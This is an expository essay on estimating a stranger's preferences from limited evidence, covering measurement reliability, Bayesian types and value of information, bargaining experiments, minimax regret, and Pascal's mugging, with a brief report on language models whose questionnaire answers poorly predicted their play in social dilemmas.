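The measures differ widely in reliability. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues compared many measures of risk-taking and retested some participants about six months later. Results from questionnaires about habits and attitudes were considerably more stable than results from tasks in which people chose between gambles or took risks for money. Measures of social preferences can be even more stable. In 2011, Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf reported a correlation of about 0.9 between two sessions of a test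 in which people make six choices about dividing money with someone else. But the sessions were close together, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

Most such tests combine several choices, and an observer in a single encounter often sees only one. If a test has k equally informative choices and a reliability of r, the reliability of one choice is

r / (k − (k − 1)r).

The reliability of a single choice is 0.6 if it comes from a six-choice test with r = 0.9, but only 0.09 if it comes from a ten-choice test with r = 0.5. Suppose the average score is 50 and the stranger's one choice corresponds to a score of 80. The best estimate of her score is then 68 in the first case and 53 in the second, so in the second case the observer should still treat her almost exactly like an average person.

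A low retest correlation can mean that people changed or that the test was noisy. Comparing correlations over short and long intervals can help distinguish the two. If the correlation is 0.5 after a day and still 0.5 after a year, the test is noisy but the preference is stable. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over that time, people's preferences have probably shifted. Researchers have to test people at least three times to make this comparison.

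### Correcting for measurement error

Noise can also make a stable preference look as if it changes from one situation to another. Suppose people's willingness to gamble and their willingness to invest in risky shares have a true correlation of 0.8, but each measure has a reliability of 0.5. The correlation that a researcher sees is

0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4.

Most of the disagreement between the results in the two settings comes from the measures, so the researcher might mistakenly conclude that people who take risks in one setting often avoid them in the other.

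In 2019 Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv proposed a correction that requires measuring the same thing twice. If two answers contain the same preference but independent errors, the part they have in common comes from the preference. Researchers can then use one answer to predict the other and remove much of the noise. When Gillen and his colleagues applied this to repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology, the conclusions of three well-known experiments changed substantially. One experiment had found that women are less willing than men to enter competitions, even after allowing for risk attitudes and overconfidence. With better corrections for error, those two factors accounted for the gap.

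Some of the apparent instability in people's preferences therefore comes from poor measurement, so an inferred preference may last longer than it appears to. But the correction requires a group of people who have each answered at least twice. It can show how much to trust one answer from someone like the stranger, but it can't remove the error from her answer.

The method also assumes that people don't repeat their errors. A seller who wrongly thinks she will receive the price she names may ask 80 for an object she values at 60, and ask 80 again next week. Her two answers agree, so the method would treat her misunderstanding as part of her preference.

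### Language models in different games

Language models allow a more thorough test than people do of whether preferences carry over between situations, because a model will answer thousands of questions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models fifteen tests of preferences, ten standard and five of their own design, and had them play three kinds of social dilemma with a scripted partner. Players contributed to a public good in the first, had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss in the second, and drew on a resource that could run out in the third. The researchers fitted a utility function to the choices, with weights for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, and estimated the model's decision errors at the same time.

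The models' test answers were a poor guide to how they played the games. When the models had no instructions about what to value, their test answers gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, and a high weight to the environment. But in all three games, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The gap remained in the final round, where a failure to plan ahead can't explain it.

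Choices in one game were a better guide to choices in another. When models were instructed to hold particular values, a utility function and error rates fitted to their choices in one game usually predicted their choices in a second game at least as accurately as assuming that they followed their instructions perfectly. Some of these predictions were less accurate, and fits from the game about avoiding a shared loss best predicted choices in the other two. An observer who wants to know how such a model will behave in a conflict of interest should therefore prefer to watch it in a similar conflict rather than give it such tests.

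Abels and colleagues caution that they used only one wording for each game and that the models knew their partner's rule in advance. Each model also started every game afresh, so the study measured consistency between situations, not whether a preference lasts over time. The results may not apply to people, because some of the standard tests do predict people's behaviour when money is at stake. The researchers collected about 1,400 episodes of play for each combination of model, instructions and game, and an observer who saw only one episode would have far less evidence for predicting play in the next game.

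## Using the estimate in an expected-value calculation

After one encounter, an observer seldom knows what a stranger values, but he still has to decide whether to trust her, what to offer her, or whether to believe her. Harsanyi proposed that a player in this position choose the act with the highest expected payoff. For each act, the observer predicts how each type of stranger would respond and weights his resulting payoff by the probability of that type.

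Types can differ in more than their values. Harsanyi gives the example of two competing firms, neither of which knows the other's costs, its financial resources or how much it has learned about its rival. The observer also may not know what the stranger is able to do. If he can't tell whether she could take him to court, he can include one type who could and one who couldn't. Harsanyi would give the second type such a low payoff for going to court that she would never choose it.

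### Whether to trust her

Suppose the observer gains 5 if he trusts the stranger and she honours his trust, loses 10 if she betrays it, and gets 0 if he declines to trust her. Reliable strangers always honour trust and unreliable ones always betray it. If she is reliable with probability p, trusting her is worth

5p − 10(1 − p) = 15p − 10.

At p = 0.6 this is −1, so he should decline even though she is probably reliable. He breaks even at p = 2/3.

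Suppose she then does something that is twice as likely from a reliable stranger as from an unreliable one. The odds that she is reliable rise from 1.5 to 3, the probability rises to 0.75, and the expected value of trusting her becomes +1.25. If the likelihood ratio were only 1.2, the odds would rise to 1.8 and the probability to about 0.64, and the expected value would still be negative, at −0.36. His decision changes only if the ratio is above 4/3.

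The result also depends on how well he predicts each type's behaviour. If reliable strangers let people down one time in ten, trusting one is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 instead of 5. At p = 0.75, the value of trusting the stranger then falls from 1.25 to about 0.13.

The stranger in this example acts after the observer, so she doesn't have to guess what he will do. When both act at once, what a stranger of each type does may depend on what she expects him to do. Harsanyi mostly assumes that the players' probabilities come from one distribution of types that they both know, which lets each work out what the other expects. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968) also covers players whose probabilities could not have come from any single distribution. The observer and the stranger may be in that position if they grew up in different places, and he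 would then have to estimate her probabilities as well as her values.

### What another observation is worth

Before deciding, the observer may be able to look for a further sign, for instance by asking to see a reference. Suppose reliable strangers give the sign 80% of the time and others give it 40% of the time. At p = 0.6, he sees the sign with probability

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64,

and trusting her is then worth 1.25. If he doesn't see it, the probability that she is reliable falls to 1/3 and he declines. Looking for the sign is therefore worth 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8 to him, compared with the 0 he would get by declining straight away. He should pay up to 0.8 to see whether it appears. Learning her type for certain would be worth 0.6 × 5 = 3.

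The same sign is worth different amounts to observers who start with different probabilities.

| Probability that she is reliable | Best expected payoff without looking | Best expected payoff after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

If the observer's initial probability is 0.4, he would decline even if he looked and saw the sign. If it is 0.9, he would trust her even if he looked and didn't see it. Looking raises his expected value only if his initial probability is between 1/2 and 6/7, and raises it most at 2/3, where he has no preference between trusting and declining before he looks.

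The value of information therefore differs from the reduction in entropy used earlier to compare questions. The sign reduces entropy by about 0.12 bits on average whether the observer starts at 0.4 or 0.6, but it helps him decide only if he starts at 0.6. It also stops helping if unreliable strangers learn what he is looking for and give the sign as often as reliable ones do.

### Why a best guess is not enough

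In the trust decision, an observer can sometimes replace the whole list of types with his single best guess about the stranger without doing harm. If he thinks the probability p that she is reliable is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, he can act as if it were 0.6, because the value of trusting her rises linearly with p.

In bargaining, the same shortcut can be costly. Suppose the observer proposes how to divide 10 coins, and the stranger accepts if her share is at least as large as some minimum. If she refuses, neither gets anything. He thinks her minimum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. If he offers x coins, and x is no more than 4, she accepts with probability x/4, so he earns on average

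(10 − x) × x/4.

His best guess is that her minimum is 2. Offering 2 earns him 8 coins half the time, or 4 on average, while offering 4 earns him 6 every time.

The best guess does badly because an offer that is one coin too high costs him one coin, while an offer that is slightly too low costs him the whole deal. If he knew her minimum exactly, he would offer just that and earn 8 coins on average, so finding it out would be worth up to 2 coins.

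The best offer is sometimes too low to satisfy every type. If her minimum were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, an offer of 8 would earn him only 2 coins. His best offer would be 5, even though she would refuse it three times in eight.

### Offers to real people

Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, in *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (2004), tested this method in a one-shot negotiation game called Colored Trails. Two players each have four coloured tiles and a piece on a board of 16 coloured squares, and a player must give up a tile of the matching colour to move onto a square. A player scores 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover tile, and loses 10 for each square they finish short of the goal. One player proposes an exchange of tiles, and the other accepts or rejects it.

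The researchers recorded 192 games between people and used them to estimate what responders care about. In their model, a responder's utility u from a proposed trade is a weighted sum of her own gain, the two players' combined gain, how far ahead of the proposer she would finish, and how much more she would gain from the trade than he would. She chooses by the logit rule, so she accepts 50% of the time when u is 0 and 88% when u is 2. Different types of responder weight the four considerations differently.

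The researchers used a model with two types of responder, both of which cared a good deal about the combined gain. The smaller group, 36% of responders, cared more about finishing ahead, and the rest cared more about getting the larger gain from the trade. When the researchers fitted a single type to the same data, they got a highly competitive responder who would hurt the other player to do better. They didn't test the one-type model in play, so the experiment doesn't show how much distinguishing between types helped.

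A program then used the two-type model to choose the offer with the highest expected score. The researchers compared it with human proposers and with two programs based on game theory. One followed the Nash equilibrium, which in this game means keeping as much as possible without leaving the responder worse off. The other followed Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' utilities. The comparison used 21 games against new responders, who thought all the proposers were people.

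| Proposer | Total points | Offers accepted | Offers rejected | Games with no offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program using the two types | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining program | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium program | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

In one game, the proposer would have finished with 75 points and the responder with 150 without a trade. The equilibrium program proposed a trade that would have given them 180 and 155, and the responder turned it down. The program using the two types proposed a trade that gave them 170 each, and the responder accepted. Asking for 170 instead of 180 reduces the proposer's gain from 105 to 95, so it increases the expected gain if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than about a tenth, for instance from 80% to 89%.

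The program also asked for favours. In another game, it proposed a trade that raised its own score from 45 to 70 and lowered the responder's from 170 to 150. Only one responder in the original data had agreed to a trade of this kind, but the program tried it four times and people consistently accepted.

The program's lead over human proposers is uncertain because it comes from only 21 games and was significant only at the 10% level, though its lead over the equilibrium program was significant at 5%. The program also learned nothing about its individual opponent. Its advantage came from information about how responders vary, which an observer can learn before meeting the stranger.

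An observer who relies on such a model can do worse than one who copies what people usually do. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, used a version of the game in which two proposers compete for one responder and can't see each other's tiles. Three programs chose the offer with the highest expected gain for themselves, and three others made the offer that a model predicted a person would be most likely to make. Over 45 games, the programs that maximised expected gain earned between 1,427 and 1,575 points, while human proposers earned 1,693 and the best imitator earned 1,739. But the simplest imitator, whose model of human proposers left out reasoning about the other players, earned only 574.

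Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that their model of the responder overestimated how often people would accept aggressive offers. A program that searches for the highest expected gain is especially exposed to such errors, because it tends to pick offers that the model is too optimistic about. With the 10 coins, an observer who wrongly believes that nobody's minimum is above 2 will offer 2 and expect to earn 8. If minimums range from 0 to 4, he earns 4 on average, when he could have earned 6.

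### When her welfare counts too

So far the observer has cared only about his own payoff and has used the stranger's utility function only to predict what she will do. If he also cares how she fares, he has to add her gains to his own. The unit of her utility scale is arbitrary, so he can't learn from her choices how to convert her units into his.

Suppose that he loses 1 on average by trusting her, as he did at p = 0.6, and that either type gains 0.5 from being trusted, on a scale where her worst outcome is 0 and her best is 1. If he adds the two numbers, he gets −0.5 and declines. But he could just as well have measured her utility on a scale from 0 to 10. Her gain would then be 5, the total would be +4, and he would trust her.

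He could measure both people's gains in coins, but a coin usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. He could also score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, but that would treat someone who cares intensely about the outcome the same as someone who hardly cares. The scores would also depend on which outcomes he includes. Adding a terrible outcome to the bottom of her scale would push her other scores close to 1 and make her gain from his trust look tiny.

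People often assume that a stranger's joys and pains are about as strong as their own would be in her place. This assumes that people are similar, so it is less reliable the less the stranger resembles the observer.

An observer who is unsure of her type and wants to act for her sake also has to compare how strongly each possible type would feel, even though she is only one of them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she would like a surprise party and a 40% chance that she would hate one. If the party would please the first type as much as it would upset the second, its expected value to her is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and he should hold it. If it would upset the second type five times as much as it would please the first, the expected value is 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, and he should not. He doesn't need this comparison to predict whether she would come to the party, because he can then give each type its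 own scale.

He can sometimes avoid making the comparison. He doesn't need a common unit to choose a gift that every type would like and that he loses nothing by giving. He can also ask her whether she wants a party, so that only a type who likes parties gets one, provided that she knows what she wants and doesn't mind being asked. Even when he can't avoid the comparison, he may not need an exact conversion rate. In the trust decision, he only has to judge whether her gain is worth more to him than the 1 unit he expects to lose.

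### Deciding without probabilities

An observer who doubts his probabilities might prefer a rule that doesn't use them. Leonard Savage proposed one, now called minimax regret, in 1951. The observer's regret is the difference between what he gets and the most he could have got if he had known the stranger's type. He chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Regret if she is reliable | Regret if she is unreliable | Largest regret |
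|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Decline | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Under the rule, he declines. He would still decline if he were 99% sure that she was reliable, even though trusting her would then be worth 4.85 on average. Evidence can change his decision under the rule only by eliminating a type, which a single choice rarely does.

In the bargaining example, minimax regret gives the same answer as expected value. If the observer offers 4 coins, his regret is greatest if she would have accepted 0 coins, and it is then 4. If he offers 2, her minimum may be just above 2, and he will have missed out on nearly 8 coins.

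The observer can use some evidence without claiming a precise probability. Suppose he is confident only that the probability of her being reliable is between 0.6 and 0.8. Trusting her is then worth between −1 and +2, compared with 0 for declining. He could lose up to 1 by trusting her or miss out on up to 2 by declining. He trusts her because that carries the smaller possible loss.

Minimax regret can also change his choice when he gains an option he doesn't take. Suppose he could also make the stranger a larger loan, which would earn 12 if she is reliable and lose 20 if she isn't. Declining would now have a regret of 12 if she is reliable, because he would have missed the larger loan. The largest regret is 10 for trusting her, 12 for declining and 20 for the larger loan, so he now trusts her. Anyone who watched him make both decisions would see him violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

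Minimax regret fails when someone makes a large enough promise. If a stranger offers a million coins tomorrow for one coin today, the observer's largest regret is 1 if he pays and nearly a million if he refuses. The rule therefore requires him to pay, however unlikely she is to keep her word. Expected value takes that likelihood into account, but larger promises cause problems for it too.

### Pascal's mugging

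Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet, which is worth as much to Pascal as one happy day. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he both has them and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

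10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over his wallet.

Pascal might have escaped by giving a smaller probability, but the mugger could then have made a bigger promise. Yudkowsky explains why the promised amount can grow faster than its probability shrinks. In common formal versions of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. But a short program can describe a gigantic number. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. Each extra arrow makes the description only slightly longer but the number vastly larger. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way might let such threats override everything else, whereas a person would dismiss them.

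### Who would say such a thing?

Bostrom's mugger argues that his word must count at least a little in his favour. But it should raise Pascal's belief in his powers only if someone with those powers is more likely to say it than someone without them. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that a being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would be unlikely to ask for a wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger has no such power.

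Suppose a swindler would make this request in one encounter in a thousand, and a being with real powers would make it in one in a million. The likelihood ratio is then 1/1,000, so a probability that was 10⁻¹⁶ before the request falls to 10⁻¹⁹ after it. If the promise is still 10¹⁸ days, the expected benefit falls from 100 days to a tenth of a day, and Pascal should keep his wallet. But a promise a thousand times as large would bring the expected benefit back to 100 days, unless larger promises are stronger evidence of a swindle.

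Pascal must also consider what might happen if he refuses. Let p be the probability that he gets N happy days if he pays, and q the probability that he gets them if he doesn't. Paying is worth

(p − q)N − 1.

Hiller and Hasan suggest that another visitor from the mugger's dimension might reward Pascal for refusing. If that is as likely as a reward for paying, p equals q, and the promise makes no difference to what Pascal should do, however large it is. In their view, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to what might follow from paying and away from equally strange things that might follow from refusing.

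This argument works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. If p is 10⁻¹⁶ and q is smaller by only one part in a million, a promise of 10²⁴ days is worth an expected 100 days. Yudkowsky feared that such tiny differences would dominate the decision. One reader of his post argued that a difference is likely, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan accept that Pascal should perhaps pay if the two sides don't balance, but argue that he has no reason to favour either. That is a good reason not to guess which probability is larger, but a weaker reason to be certain that they are equal.

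Their reply does not require Pascal to ignore small risks in general. Suppose the mugger might knock him out. Stepping back makes the blow less likely at every moment and creates no equally likely danger. Pascal should therefore count the risk, even if he divides it into quadrillionths of a second so that the chance of a blow in each one is tiny.

A policy of paying will also attract more muggers. Suppose ten strangers each ask the observer for 1 coin and promise 20 in return, and one keeps her word. If he pays all ten, he spends 10 coins and gets 20 back. If news of his generosity then triples the number of liars from 9 to 27, he spends 28 coins to get 20 back. A policy of refusing can deter muggers. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail removes the problem in Yudkowsky's version, where the mugger makes a threat. That policy wouldn't settle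 Bostrom's version, where the mugger offers a trade that would benefit both sides if he were honest. Even with a thousand extra liars for each honest mugger, paying would still have a positive expected value if the honest one could deliver a large enough reward.

### How fast belief must fall

Pascal's expected gain from paying a mugger has an upper limit only if his belief in a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows. If P(N) is his probability that paying will bring him N happy days, and he ignores what might happen if he refuses, his expected gain is N × P(N) − 1. This stays below a fixed limit for every N only if P(N) is never more than some constant divided by N.

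| Pascal's probability P(N) | Expected days from a promise of 10¹² | Expected days from a promise of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶, whatever the promise | 0.0001 | 100,000,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰/√N | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.01/N | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01/N² | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²⁶ |

If Pascal assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁰/√N to a promise of N happy days, he becomes more sceptical as the promise grows, but his expected benefit still grows without limit. If he assigns 0.01/N, his expected benefit is a hundredth of a day for every promise, so he always keeps his wallet. If the constant were 7,300 instead of 0.01, his expected benefit from large promises would still be limited, but to about twenty years of happy days, and he would give up a great deal for that.

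Even a probability of 0.01/N may not be low enough if other visitors are making promises too. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal adopts a probability that falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. The mugger then announces that if he was going to promise x days, another 2ˣ visitors are silently promising x days each. When Pascal adds up the expected benefits over all the promises he might get, the total has no limit. He can restore a limit by making his probabilities fall exponentially, but the mugger complains that Pascal is choosing them only to avoid paying.

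### Reasons for belief to fall

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares the mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins, so few people would agree to go first. Pascal makes the mistake of going first when he gives a probability for any promise the mugger might make and then lets the mugger choose the promise. Baumann points out that earlier in Bostrom's dialogue Pascal gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of getting 20,000, and that the mugger doesn't object.

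When the mugger promises money, Pascal has good reason to lower the probability as the sum grows, because few muggers have 20,000 livres. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that with magic, the same power would produce every reward. If the mugger can create any number of happy days, he can create 10²⁴ as easily as 10¹². Pascal's probability would then never fall below the probability that the mugger is honest and has unlimited power, so a large enough promise would outweigh it. Baumann shows why Pascal should wait for the promise before giving a probability, but Pascal can't work out what the probability should be just by waiting.

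The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the probability to fall in proportion to the size of the promise. According to a description on the forum LessWrong, his idea is that a hypothesis should lose probability if it puts us in a surprisingly special position to affect many people who can't affect us in the same way. If one person decides the fate of N others, at most about one person in N can be in that position. Dividing the probability by N cancels the N lives at stake, so a threat to a trillion people has no more weight in expectation than a threat to a few.

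Hanson's penalty fits Yudkowsky's threat better than Bostrom's promise. Pascal would receive all the happy days himself, so the story doesn't require N other people, and it isn't obvious that he should divide his probability by the number of days. The penalty also makes some truths almost impossible to believe. Someone who could save 10³⁰ people would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of around 10³⁰ to cancel the penalty. No single sight or sound is likely to provide that, since the chance of hallucinating it is surely greater than one in 10³⁰.

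Pascal can also avoid paying by limiting utility instead of belief. If no outcome is ever worth more to him than B happy days, a promise with probability 10⁻¹⁶ is worth at most B × 10⁻¹⁶. With a limit of a million days, that is one ten-billionth of a day, whatever the mugger promises. The limit has to be low enough, though, because Pascal would still pay if it were 10¹⁸ days.

Bostrom's Pascal can't use this defence, because he thinks that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and that this scaling continues without limit. People who share his view may feel that an awkward decision isn't enough reason to change what they value. A limit also has the odd result that saving another billion people would be worth almost nothing near the top of the scale. But having no limit causes problems even without a mugger. According to LessWrong, Peter de Blanc proved that if an agent gives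 some probability to every computable hypothesis and its utilities can grow without limit, the expected utility of every outcome may be undefined. According to the same account, this doesn't show that every agent with unbounded utility is inconsistent. An agent might avoid the result by giving some hypotheses zero probability.

A limit on how much anyone's gain can count is also useful when a stranger exaggerates her feelings instead of her powers. She might tell the observer that a jar of honey means more to her than his whole life means to him. None of her choices could refute this, because they don't establish a common unit for comparing her feelings with his. If he gives the claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true and never counts anyone's gain as more than 1,000 of his own units, the claim adds at most 0.001 units to the expected value of giving her the honey.
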